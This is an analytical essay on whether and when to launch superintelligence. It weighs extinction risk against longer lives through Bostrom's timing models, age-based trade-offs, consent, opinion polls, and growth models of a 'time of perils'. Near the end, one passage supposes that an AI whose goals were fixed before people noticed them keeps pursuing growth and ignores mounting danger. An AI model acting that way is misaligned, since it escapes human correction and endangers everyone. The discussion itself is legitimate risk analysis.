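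Long-term effects are usually hard to predict, but extinction is an exception because it is permanent. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill discuss influencing which "attractor state" the world ends up in, meaning a condition that tends to last once entered. Extinction is the clearest example. To know that a failed launch would leave nobody alive in a million years, we only have to predict that it would kill everyone in the next few decades. People who care only about the living have to make the same prediction.

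It is much harder to predict how large the future would be if humanity survived. *Strong longtermism is simply correct*, an EA Forum post, mentions estimates as high as 10⁵⁸ people, and such figures deserve little trust. But Binder's formula doesn't use them, and on a mixed view even a far smaller future would still matter. Dividing Bostrom's 10²³ century-long lives by a trillion to allow for doubt leaves about 10 trillion years of life, close to what 8 billion people would get from living 1,400 years each. This corresponds to the second row in the table of mixed views, where the best wait is about 16 years.

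The future could also turn out badly. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper acknowledges that someone who expects humanity's long-term survival to be bad on balance might see early extinction as the lesser evil. If the future had a 60 per cent chance of being good and a 40 per cent chance of being equally bad, its expected value would be four-fifths lower than if a good future were certain, but still positive. Someone who thought a bad future more likely than a good one would have no impersonal reason to protect humanity's survival, but would have a strong reason to try to improve its prospects. Southan's *Summary* of a paper by Andreas Mogensen notes that it is controversial whether adding happy people to the world is good in itself. People who think it is not can still care about how well future people live, unless they also accept the strict person-affecting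 answer to the non-identity problem.

Unpredictability is most damaging to estimates of what a delay would achieve. A pause might give researchers time to make superintelligence safer, or it might move the work to less careful developers. As a reader of the EA Forum post argued, an honest estimate of an action's value has to include the chance that the estimate is wrong. If delay barely reduces the risk, concern for future people gives us much less reason to wait. The case for speed is also uncertain, because Bostrom's model depends on an estimate of how quickly safety improves, and its figure of 1,400 years is a prediction about how people will be living in the thirty-fifth century.

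## Age, poverty and consent

Bostrom's main models treat everyone now alive as one average person with 40 years left. But some people have only weeks left and others have most of a century, so the launch date that is best for the average person can be very bad for many real people.

### The same gamble at 20 and at 80

*United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives the number of years Americans can expect to live if death rates at each age stay at their 2024 level. A 20-year-old has 59.7 years left on average and a 0.07 per cent chance of dying within a year. An 80-year-old has 9.4 years left on average and a 4.6 per cent chance of dying within a year, about 65 times as high.

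Suppose a successful launch of superintelligence would add 20 years to the lives of a 20-year-old, who can otherwise expect to live another 59.7 years, and an 80-year-old, who can expect another 9.4. Under the go/no-go rule, launching raises the 20-year-old's life expectancy only if the risk is below 1 − 59.7/79.7, or about 25 per cent. For the 80-year-old, the limit is 1 − 9.4/29.4, or about 68 per cent. At a risk of 30 per cent, the 80-year-old would gain about 11 years on average and the 20-year-old would lose about 4. Their average life expectancy would rise, so a decision based only on that average would favour the launch even though it shortens the 20-year-old's expected life.

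If success would bring 1,400 years instead of 20, both of them should accept almost any risk rather than never launch, but they would still disagree about when to launch. The last two columns of the table follow Bostrom's main example in assuming that success brings 1,400 years and that the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, but they use the actual death rate at each age.

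| Age now | Highest risk worth taking for 20 more years | Highest risk worth taking for 1,400 years | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 96% | about 29 years | 2.5% |
| 80 | 68% | 99% | about 3 years | 37% |

Only about 4 per cent of 80-year-olds live another 20 years, so the older person would almost certainly die waiting for the younger one's best date. Launching on the older person's date would expose the younger one to a 37 per cent risk instead of 2.5 per cent. Bostrom's model gives a 9.4-year wait for the average person, which suits neither of them.

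### Why priority for the worse off favours speed

One way to settle such conflicts is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit of a given size matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off.

Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worse off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if the gamble fails and more to gain if it succeeds. The old and sick are also less able to wait for better odds. At a risk of 40 per cent, the 80-year-old in the 20-year case gains about 8 years and the 20-year-old loses about 12. The gamble isn't worth taking if their years count equally, but would be if the 80-year-old's years counted one and a half times as much.

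Poor countries have younger populations, but their people still have less time to wait, because they have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. According to Bostrom, the gap in life expectancy at birth between the richest and poorest countries can exceed 25 years. The gap in average years left is much narrower. There are also gaps within rich countries. In the tables from Arias and colleagues, 20-year-olds have 52.5 years left if they are American Indian or Alaska Native and 66.3 if they are Asian American. With 20 extra years on offer, the highest acceptable risk is 28 per cent for the first group and 23 per cent for the second, a much smaller difference than age makes.

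The argument is weaker for poverty than for age, because it assumes that poor people would share in the benefits. If a launch added 20 years to lives in rich countries and nothing to lives in poor ones, people in poor countries would face the same risk of extinction for no gain, and they should refuse any risk. Bostrom accepts that the country leading AI development might benefit more than others but leaves the question outside the paper's scope, though it seems too important to leave out of an argument about priority for the poor. Many Americans are pessimistic about how the benefits will be shared even within their own country. In the poll behind Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 44 per cent of registered voters expected AI to increase income inequality over the next five years and 20 per cent expected a decrease.

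### Who counts as worse off

An 80-year-old is worse off than a 20-year-old in one sense, because she has fewer years left, but she has also had 60 more years of life. If people who have lived longer count as better off, the young get priority and the best launch date moves later.

Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to count only the years people have already lived. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die of a genetic condition at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. It is hard to believe that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to the drug just because he has lived fewer years.

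But counting only the years people have left is also a mistake. Suppose a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old will both die this month without treatment, and the only dose would give either of them ten more years. They have the same time left and would gain the same amount, but most of us would give the dose to the 20-year-old.

Comparing total lifespans handles both cases well. The two patients with the genetic condition would both die at 30, so their claims are equal, and dying at 20 is much worse than dying at 70. Bostrom also finds this measure more plausible, and expects it to favour speed in rich countries. If medicine keeps improving at its recent pace, today's children will live to older ages than today's 80-year-olds, who would then have some of the shortest total lives of people now alive.

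That depends on the improvement continuing. At 2024 death rates, an American aged 20 can expect to die at about 80, and one aged 80 at about 89. So the young are worse off unless medical progress adds about ten years to their lives. It may well do so over six decades, but in 2024 life expectancy for white, Black and Asian Americans had only just returned to its 2019 level. Even Bostrom is unsure which way this measure points in poor countries, partly because so many children die there.

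A breakthrough against ageing that did not need superintelligence would create a sharper divide. If it arrived in 30 years and let people live to 200, anyone who died in the 29th year would miss more than a century of life. People young enough to reach the breakthrough would have a reason to wait for superintelligence. Those too old to reach it would be by far the worst off measured by total lifespan, which Bostrom counts as a further reason to develop superintelligence quickly.

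### Whether a life is complete at seventy

Some people think that dying at 40 is a tragedy but that someone who reaches about 70 has had a full life, and that more years would add little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view. It favours a much later launch, because it removes most of the benefit of living to 1,400, while young people still risk losing the decades before 70.

If only years before 70 count, an American aged 20 can already expect to live about 47 of the remaining 50, according to the life tables. Holding the death rate at 1 in 1,400 a year would raise this to about 49. The highest risk worth taking for this gain is about 4 per cent, compared with 96 per cent if every year counts. An 80-year-old would have nothing to gain or lose. A better quality of life after the launch would raise the 20-year-old's limit, but life would have to be far better for the limit to approach 96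 per cent.

Bostrom suspects that the view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. A healthy 75-year-old with healthy friends might want another decade as much as anyone. He adds that even people who are old and ill often want to go on living, and cites a study of hospital patients.

For *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older* (1998), Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues interviewed 414 patients at four American medical centres. They asked each patient how much of a year in their current health they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. Although fewer than a third rated their quality of life as excellent or very good, 68.6 per cent would give up at most one month out of twelve. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*, 41 per cent would give up no time at all. Relatives and others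 who made decisions for the patients tended to underestimate how much the patients wanted to live. Survivors who were asked again a year later were willing to give up even less time.

Preferences varied a lot, and 6 per cent of patients would have traded a year in their current health for two weeks or less in excellent health. The study also excluded people in hospice care and anyone who couldn't understand the question, so it probably missed many of the patients who least wanted to go on living. Still, it is good evidence that most very old patients who can be asked do not think of their lives as finished. It doesn't show whether they would want another thousand years or would risk anybody's life to get them.

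The study also counts against part of Bostrom's argument, because sick people seem to value their remaining time almost as much as healthy people do, even if they may have less of it to lose. On average, the patients valued a year in their current health as much as 9.7 months in excellent health, so perfect health would make each year only about a quarter better. For the 80-year-old offered 20 more years, that improvement raises the highest acceptable risk from 68 to 74 per cent.

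One can still argue on grounds of fairness for putting the young first. On what bioethicists call the "fair innings" view, everyone should get the chance of a normal lifespan before anyone gets extra. An 80-year-old who loves life may therefore still have a weaker claim than a 20-year-old, who has had a quarter as much of it. Bostrom notes that the view's supporters would presumably raise the target if living to 500 became normal.

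### Whether people want the trade

Surveys suggest that people want longer lives if they can stay healthy. *Bridging expectations and science*, a review of longevity research, cites a survey by Donner and colleagues in which 79.7 per cent wanted to live past 120 if guaranteed good physical and mental health, and 53.1 per cent wanted to live indefinitely. Without that guarantee, 65.3 per cent would have chosen to live only to 85. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes an unpublished survey of 198 British people, 69 per cent of whom preferred a world of 2 million people living to 100 over one of 64 million living to 75. Their preference for longer lives weakened only at around 150 years.

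Many Americans seem unwilling to give up everyday pleasures for a longer life. *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (McKeever, 2026) reports a poll of 1,000 American adults in which a third would give up alcohol for ten more healthy years, but only 15 per cent would give up their favourite food. After hearing that new longevity treatments might cause problems such as cancer, 48 per cent wanted trials to proceed only with extreme caution, and 13 per cent wanted them to proceed rapidly. About two-thirds worried that only the very rich would get such treatments. When Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2013 about treatments that would let the average person live to at least 120, 51 per cent thought the treatments would be bad for society and 41 per cent thought they would be good.

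Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent held this view in February, while 19 per cent were happy with the pace and 2 per cent wanted it faster. An AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) found 64, 27 and 8 per cent respectively. In a May poll by YouGov (2026), 71 per cent thought AI was moving too fast.

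Majorities are even larger when polls ask people to choose between speed and care. In December 2025, about 80 per cent of the 1,001 voters in the Fox News poll preferred careful development to manage risks, while 20 per cent preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, found that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. The wording may have raised these figures, since few people would oppose something described as "careful" or "safe". *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a CBS News survey of 2,051 adults in September, found that very few wanted AI stopped altogether, partly because respondents hoped for medical advances.

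If people wanted only to maximise their own years of life, support for faster progress should rise with age. In the Fox News poll, voters over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to favour rapid development, and the AP-NORC poll found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. Other polls point the opposite way. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that 91 per cent of Baby Boomers and 74 per cent of Gen Z wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower. YouGov found that 28 per cent of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18 per cent of older adults.

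Bostrom points out that what people say they want may differ from what would serve their own interests. An old man may want a later launch for his granddaughter's sake, or may doubt that AI will ever cure ageing. Most people who answer these polls are probably thinking of jobs, misinformation and chatbots, and none of the questions mentions a cure for ageing. Kruger, in *Should we build ASI?*, presents the choice more directly, as a 90 per cent chance of a world without disease where people live as long as they like and a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies. Until pollsters ask large samples in many countries a question like that, we can say that Americans want AI to slow down, but we don't know what risk they would accept for a much longer life.

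### Asking everyone first

In Haggstrom's *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), a taxi driver reaches a bridge that has started to lift and asks the family in the back whether he should try to jump it. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible family would say no. Haggstrom objects that AI companies may be risking eight billion lives and, unlike the driver, have asked almost nobody.

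Bostrom could reply that the passengers are on their way to hospital and the delay might kill them. That would make the jump more reasonable, but the driver should still ask them first.

Informed consent is hard to get from eight billion people. In medicine, each patient can refuse. If every person on Earth could veto a technology, nobody could ever build anything that put strangers at risk. But the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Haggstrom cites, thinks a weaker rule should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Haggstrom therefore asks for democratic rather than individual consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his later reply to Bostrom, he suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

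A majority vote would be a great improvement on a decision by a few executives, but it would still let some people risk the lives of others. Democracies routinely do this when they approve power stations or set speed limits, though the risk to each person is usually tiny. Children, who have the most years to lose, could not vote. People who consented to one launch might also not consent to the next. Haggstrom points out that if people accepted a 2 per cent risk of extinction for each new AI model, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

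The polls suggest that Americans have not given this kind of consent, but also that most don't want a permanent ban. The consent objection therefore supports waiting for agreement more than it supports giving up the technology.

### Letting people die and putting them at risk

Supporters of faster progress can answer that nobody asks the people who die during a delay for their consent either. Some of those people would have wanted to take the risk, and a majority that voted to wait would be deciding for them.

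Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that we put other people at risk every day. Drivers sometimes kill pedestrians, and anyone who goes out with a cough may pass on a fatal infection. If it were always wrong to risk a stranger's life without permission, it would be wrong even to leave the house. Decker concludes that the argument has to be about the size of the risks.

If an AI launch had a one in a trillion chance of killing everyone, hardly anyone would insist on a world vote. Driving is also acceptable partly because the risk is small, but there are other reasons. Philosophers of risk, including Hansson, often say that we may expose people to a danger if it is part of a fair system that also benefits them. Most of us benefit from the roads that put us in danger, and traffic laws, licences and insurance reduce the danger and pay for the harm. An AI company that risks everyone's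 life for profits that go mostly to its shareholders is in a different position, unless the cures its AI helped develop would reach everyone.

A thought experiment can test whether letting people die is as bad as putting them at risk. In a town of 1,000 people, an illness will kill 100 this year. The health department has a drug that would save all 100, but it works only if the department puts it in the water supply, and it has a 5 per cent chance of killing the whole town. The drug halves the expected number of deaths, from 100 to 50. Even so, most people would say that the department must ask the town first. If the town refused, few would accuse the department of killing the 100.

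So it seems to take more to justify imposing a deadly risk than to justify not preventing deaths, even when taking the risk would mean fewer expected deaths. Some philosophers reject this because they think a death from the illness is as bad as a death from the drug. They think the department should choose whichever option has fewer expected deaths. They would still have to count the danger that officials who don't need permission will misjudge the odds, which is a good practical reason to ask for it.

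The example is less helpful to people who want to ban AI by law. A government that stops a willing company from developing a cure is acting, and it has to justify the deaths that follow. If the town had voted for the drug and one official had locked it away, we would hold him partly responsible for the 100. But stopping a company from taking a risk that the public has not accepted is more like stopping an ambulance driver from speeding through a crowd. The patient may die, which would be a serious loss, but that doesn't give the driver a right to risk the lives of everyone in the street.

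Ordinary research on ageing avoids much of this conflict because only volunteers take the risk. The glaucoma patients who tried partial reprogramming could decide for themselves, and any harm from the treatment would have been limited to them. Superintelligence cannot be tested only on volunteers if a failure would kill everyone. This is a strong reason for a 20-year-old to let the ordinary research go first, but an 80-year-old could accept this argument and still expect to die before the research is finished.

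## Whether faster progress shortens the dangerous period

A civilisation that survives its present dangers could last for millions of years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress usually makes survival more likely, for two reasons. A civilisation that moves faster spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. It also gets rich sooner, and they expect rich societies to give up more for safety.

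### Less time at each dangerous level

Suppose the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is, and that one stage of development carries a hazard rate of 0.2 per cent a year and takes 100 years at the present pace. The cumulative hazard is 0.2, so the chance of surviving the stage is e^(−0.2), or about 82 per cent. At double the speed, the stage takes 50 years and the chance rises to about 90 per cent. A civilisation that stopped permanently partway through would have a 14 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and almost no chance of lasting 10,000.

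Trammell and Aschenbrenner add up the danger level by level instead of year by year. If δ(A) is the hazard rate at technology level A, and s(A) is the speed at which technology is advancing when it reaches that level, cumulative risk is

X = ∫ δ(A)/s(A) dA

Speed appears only in the denominator, so going faster through any part of the path lowers the total risk, even if the next part is more dangerous. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.05 per cent for the next 50 years, then 0.2 per cent for 100 years, and then zero. The table shows what happens if civilisation covers the same path in half the time.

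| Pace | Chance of catastrophe in the next 50 years | Chance of catastrophe ever |
|---|---|---|
| Present speed | 2.5% | 20% |
| Double speed | 6.1% | 11% |

People living through faster progress would see the danger rise early and might well conclude that progress was endangering them. In slides for a talk in January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow down. This reverses the usual view, in which people who worry about the distant future want to slow down.

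The result covers only lasting gains. A burst of progress followed by a slump can raise the total risk. In the same example, people might get through the quiet 50 years in 25 but then take 125 years over the dangerous stage instead of 100. They would reach safety on the same date, but would spend 25 more years at 0.2 per cent risk and 25 fewer at 0.05 per cent.

In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner look for the growth rate that minimises total risk, and find that it is typically positive and may easily be high. This claim is more careful than the one in the 2024 version, because it allows that beyond some rate, faster growth creates more danger than it removes.

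Even if the best speed of progress is above zero, it could be lower than the present speed. Some readers have drawn a much stronger conclusion from the paper. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post about it, concludes that "Caution must be expressed in steering and reinforcement, not in braking". The post also treats every slowdown as permanent. At a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year, stopping for ten years adds only about one percentage point of risk. If people could use those ten years to reduce later dangers by two points, they should stop.

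That possibility depends on whether the world can become safer while technology stays the same. In the formula above it can't, because the hazard rate changes only when technology does. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models an AI company whose systems become safer as researchers learn more about them, so in that model a delay can lower the total risk.

### How quickly the danger has to fall

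Faster progress can save a civilisation only if its yearly risk of destruction can eventually fall towards zero. If that risk always stays above some fixed level greater than zero, the civilisation will eventually be destroyed.

A hazard rate that falls towards zero may still fall too slowly to leave any chance of surviving indefinitely. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.2 per cent a year divided by the level of technology, which starts at 1 and rises by one each century. The hazard rate is then 0.1 per cent a year after one century and 0.067 per cent after two. But the cumulative hazard grows without limit, so the chance of survival keeps falling towards zero. It is about 40 per cent over 10,000 years and about 16 per cent over a million.

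Suppose instead that technology speeds up, reaching level 4 after one century and level 9 after two. The hazard rate falls to 0.05 per cent and then to 0.022 per cent, cumulative risk never passes 0.2, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is 82 per cent. A permanent acceleration can therefore make indefinite survival possible where it was impossible before. Doubling the original speed would not have been enough, because half of an infinite cumulative risk is still infinite, and a single leap forward would not have been enough either.

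Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude from this that a person who cares only about whether a catastrophe ever happens has nothing to lose from faster progress. If the danger will eventually fall fast enough, faster progress makes a catastrophe less likely, and otherwise a catastrophe is certain at any speed.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that, so far, they are advising people to speed up progress in the "blind hope" that a rising danger will one day start to fall. The advice is good if the danger does fall, and they use the effect of wealth to explain why it might.

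### Why a richer society might be a safer one

Pollution often gets worse as a poor country industrialises, then improves once its people are rich enough to care about clean air. Economists call this rise and fall the environmental Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner (2020) proposed that existential risk follows the same curve. On this view, we live in a time of perils because we are advanced enough to destroy ourselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it.

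According to an essay extracted in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), people tend to pay more for safety as they get richer. The essay argues that faster growth raises the danger at first but reduces the total, because it brings that spending forward. In a 2020 model by the same author, inventors choose between ordinary technology and safety technology, and the danger rises with how much people consume. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a larger economy is more dangerous in this model, other things being equal, but faster growth can still be safer.

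The 2024 model is simpler. Technology, A, grows by 2 per cent a year and sets the most that people could consume. Society chooses the share, x, that it actually consumes, and gives up the rest for safety, either by spending on things like pandemic detection or by banning risky but profitable methods. Consumption is A × x, and the hazard rate is

δ = k × A^α × x^β

where k sets the overall level of danger, α is how strongly danger rises with technology, and β is how strongly it falls when people make sacrifices. With the paper's values of α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology doubles the hazard rate if people go on consuming everything they can. Halving the share they consume cuts it to a quarter.

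An imaginary planner, who need not be a longtermist, chooses x each year to maximise everyone's expected welfare. In the simulation, the planner discounts future welfare by 2 per cent a year, and so gives very little weight to anything more than a couple of centuries away.

At first, people are so poor that every bit of consumption matters, and the future isn't worth very much to them. The planner therefore gives up no consumption for safety, and the hazard rate rises with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and the future becomes more valuable. The planner then starts giving up some consumption for safety, and the hazard rate falls from then on.

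### Why the result depends on γ

Whether the hazard rate falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. The planner keeps giving up consumption until giving up another 1 per cent would lower people's welfare by as much as the added safety would raise it.

If γ is above 1, that 1 per cent matters less and less as people get richer, while the value of the future approaches a ceiling, so the planner accepts less and less danger. With γ at 1.5, each doubling of consumption eventually cuts the hazard rate by about 29 per cent, and at 2 it cuts it by half. Since consumption keeps growing exponentially, cumulative risk stays finite and civilisation has some chance of lasting indefinitely.

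If γ is exactly 1, a 1 per cent rise in consumption is worth the same to a billionaire as to a labourer. The hazard rate then falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time in years, which is too slow for civilisation to survive in the long run. If γ is below 1, the same percentage rise is worth more to the billionaire, and the planner lets the hazard rate settle permanently at a positive level.

A γ above 1 makes wealth protective here, and the same condition made higher incomes a poor reason to risk death in Jones's models. The usual estimates of γ come from how people treat money and modest risks, but nobody has measured how a whole society would trade consumption against the risk of extinction.

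With the paper's values and γ at 1.5, technology also has to grow faster than the fifth power of time. Exponential growth at any steady rate eventually meets this condition, but adding the same amount of technology each century does not. In this model, progress that slow fails later than no progress would, but for the same reason.

### What the simulation shows

The simulation in the 2024 text starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and sets γ to 1.5. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the other inputs so that the hazard rate is about 0.1 per cent today, the Stern Review's figure, and peaks after about a century. With these inputs, civilisation has about a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival from 2024 onwards.

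The middle row of the table shows this result. The other rows come from solving the same equations with only γ changed.

| γ | Hazard rate peaks in about | Yearly hazard at the peak | Chance of long-term survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2065 | 0.25% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 2049 | 0.18% | 65% |
| 2 | 2028 | 0.12% | 84% |

All three values of γ are plausible, so the 65 per cent is more an illustration than a forecast. If γ were 1 or less, the figure would be zero.

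The dangerous period in the model is also very long. With γ at 1.5, the hazard rate doesn't drop back to today's 0.1 per cent until about 2170, and by 2250 it has fallen only to 0.07 per cent, with nearly two-fifths of the total risk still to come. By then people are giving up about 92 per cent of their potential consumption to stay safe. They can bear it because they still consume nearly eight times as much as we do, but their economy would be more like a permanent war effort than a rich country with strict laboratory rules.

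Trammell and Aschenbrenner then ask what happens if technology jumps ten years ahead today and grows at its usual rate afterwards. Civilisation skips ten years in which the hazard rate would have risen from about 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. This lowers cumulative risk by about 0.011 and raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

On the impersonal view, 0.7 points is a big gain, but it would disappear if hurrying added a one-off danger of just over 1 per cent.

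A lasting change of pace has a much larger effect. If growth doubled permanently to 4 per cent, civilisation would spend half as long at each level of technology, which would halve cumulative risk and raise the chance of survival from 65 to about 81 per cent. If growth halved to 1 per cent, the chance would fall to about 42 per cent. The gap between these figures would be slightly wider if they included changes in how much the planner sacrifices at each level of technology.

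That change comes from another effect in the model. When people expect faster growth, the future looks more valuable, so the planner starts protecting it sooner, before anyone is richer. This sounds less plausible as a description of politics, since it is hard to think of a government that tightened its biosafety rules because it expected later generations to be rich. The effect is also limited within the model, because extra wealth adds so little value when γ is above 1. At the peak of the curve, no amount of future growth could make civilisation more than about 38 per cent more valuable than it already is.

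Being richer affects safety policy in much the same way as being more patient. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that raising the level of technology by some percentage has a similar effect to cutting the planner's discount rate by a similar percentage. On this account, growth would bring the same result sought by philosophers who want governments to care more about distant generations.

### Whether anyone has shown that the danger will pass

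The philosopher David Thorstad complains that writers on existential risk have mostly asserted the time of perils hypothesis without defending it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree, and offer their model as a defence of the hypothesis. Thorstad also criticised the model in an earlier draft of their paper, and they believe the new model survives his criticism.

The 2024 model's formula at least fits the dangers people worry about better, because the danger comes from the level of technology. In the 2020 model, it came from consumption, which suits pollution but not engineered diseases. An engineered virus is dangerous because somebody knows how to make it, however little anyone consumes.

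But the model's optimistic result still depends largely on the assumption that β is greater than α. This means that if technology doubled and people put all the extra capacity into safety, keeping their consumption where it was, the hazard rate would fall. With α = 1 and β = 2, it would fall by half. If α were 2 and β were 1.5, the same choice would raise the hazard rate by about 41 per cent. Even a wise and patient planner could then save the civilisation only by letting its consumption shrink towards zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner also count as a form of destruction.

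Whether we are in a time of perils therefore depends on whether money can buy safety faster than technology creates danger. Nobody has measured α or β, and the answer probably varies from one danger to another. A rich society could pay for asteroid telescopes, better ventilation and stockpiles of protective masks, but it is much less clear what it could buy to protect itself from a superintelligent system that nobody knows how to control.

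The model also applies the same formula for centuries, which makes it rely heavily on one exponent. By 2250, when technology in the model is about 90 times as advanced as today's, giving up half of consumption still cuts the danger to a quarter, as it would now.

There is better evidence that people pay more for safety as they get richer. Health spending has risen faster than incomes, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* finds that models in which societies increasingly put safety ahead of growth seem consistent with the data. Yet most of that spending protects the people who pay for it. The record is more mixed for environmental protection, where the benefits are shared. Many rich cities have cleaned up their air, but global carbon dioxide emissions kept rising for decades after the problem was widely known, because each country pays the full cost of its own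 cuts and gets only a small part of the benefit. Existential risk seems closer to carbon dioxide than to city smog, because the benefits of reducing it are also spread across the world.

The model shows that the time of perils hypothesis is coherent, and that a danger that has risen throughout history could later fall for an ordinary economic reason. This answers those who think the hypothesis is wishful thinking, but it isn't evidence that the danger will fall.

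### Governments that fall short of the ideal planner

About 200 governments and a handful of companies, rather than a single planner, decide how much the world sacrifices for safety. Each has its own reasons to leave the sacrifice to others.

Present spending suggests that societies do too little to reduce existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that, as of 2020, the world spent around $100 million a year specifically on this. They think the figure greatly understates the real sacrifice, since it leaves out the cost of regulation and of safety work that people do for other reasons. They also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments do far less than they should, even if they discount the future at conventional rates.

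The ideal planner in the simulation does even less, giving up nothing for safety until about 2049. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this potentially unappealing and attribute it to their formula, in which the first dollar spent on safety doesn't do much more than the next. If the first few precautions were extremely cheap and effective, the planner would take them straight away, and the long-run results would stay the same. But we can't use the model as it stands to judge whether governments today are doing enough.

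Governments may respond too weakly to danger because each counts only part of the harm. If they acted as though civilisation were worth half its true value, its chance of survival in the simulation would fall from 65 to about 49 per cent. If they acted as though it were worth a tenth, the chance would be about 10 per cent. Policy this weak affects survival in the simulation far more than a ten-year leap in technology does.

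Faster progress would still lower the total risk in both cases. These governments are careless, but they get more careful as they get richer, so faster progress shortens the time they spend being careless. But when the chance of survival is 10 per cent, the ten-year leap raises it by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

Faster progress can raise the total risk when safety measures follow their own timetable. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology makes the world more dangerous while safety policies that nobody can hurry make it safer. Technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, where t is the number of centuries from now, and the policies divide the danger by (1 + t)². If the hazard rate starts at 0.1 per cent a year, cumulative risk is 0.2, and civilisation has an 82 per cent chance of lasting indefinitely. If technology instead grows as (1 + t)^1.5 and the policies stay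 the same, the danger falls too slowly for cumulative risk to level off, and the chance drops to zero.

Some safety measures seem to depend more on time than on wealth. A country can buy masks as soon as it can afford them, but trust between nuclear powers can take decades to build. Treaties, inspectors and habits of cooperation also take time, and a richer world doesn't necessarily develop them any sooner. If most of our safety depends on measures like these, the argument that greater wealth shortens the dangerous period is much weaker.

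Competition could even make wealth dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. A company can expect to gain from succeeding if the market is below a certain size, but in larger markets companies race even though success has a negative expected value. A richer world would presumably offer them a bigger market. Greater wealth makes the planner in the other model more careful, but it may not have that effect on these companies.

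Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that poor policy could overturn their result. They say that slowing technology would lower total risk only if the policy failure were severe and lasted long enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. A world of rival states and racing companies might meet this seemingly demanding condition, and their model includes neither rivals nor races.

They also reject the idea that their argument favours deregulation. In their model, growth makes civilisation safer largely because it brings severe regulation sooner, so keeping regulation permanently light would remove much of the safety benefit of faster growth. They note that some responses to calls for AI regulation, such as Andreessen's, could suggest that society should never give up much consumption for safety, and say that nothing in their paper supports this.

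### If catastrophe is certain in the end

If a civilisation is certain to suffer a catastrophe eventually, faster progress can't make the catastrophe more likely, but it can bring it forward. Most of us would rather it came in 1,000 years than in 100.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how growth could bring catastrophe sooner. If γ is below 1, the hazard rate settles at a positive level, so catastrophe is eventually certain. With γ at 0.5 and the simulation's other inputs unchanged, that level is about 0.5 per cent a year, and a civilisation that has reached it can expect to last another 200 years. A civilisation that stopped growing at today's hazard rate of 0.1 per cent could expect to last 1,000. Catastrophe is certain in both cases, but a leap forward in technology could bring it several centuries sooner.

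Growiec and Prettner describe how the danger could keep rising after AI takes over the world's most important decisions. Rapid growth might have side effects that build up slowly, such as pollution, new weapons, or people losing any sense of purpose in a world they no longer run. If people could still correct the AI's goals as they discovered these dangers, Growiec and Prettner would expect it to start protecting people, so that the hazard rate would rise and then fall. If its goals were fixed before anyone noticed them, the AI might go on pursuing growth and do nothing about the risk.

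Growiec and Prettner try several ways of linking the hazard rate to consumption. A simple calculation shows how faster growth affects civilisation's expected lifespan in two of them. Suppose the hazard rate starts at 0.1 per cent a year and rises in proportion to consumption, with no safety measures. Civilisation can then expect to last about 130 years if consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, but only 80 years if it grows by 4 per cent. In a milder version, the hazard rate rises by a fixed amount each time consumption doubles. If it again starts at 0.1 per cent, and 2 per cent growth raises it by 0.002 percentage points a year (the same as the initial rise in the first version), the expected lifespan is about 240 years, falling to 175 if growth is twice as fast. Growiec and Prettner also consider a hazard rate that levels off at a ceiling, in which case the speed of growth matters only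 until the hazard rate reaches that ceiling.

These scenarios assume that nobody, human or machine, ever responds to a danger that grows for centuries. That is as extreme as assuming an ideal planner, but in the opposite direction. Governments have often responded to dangers late and badly, but they have seldom ignored them completely.

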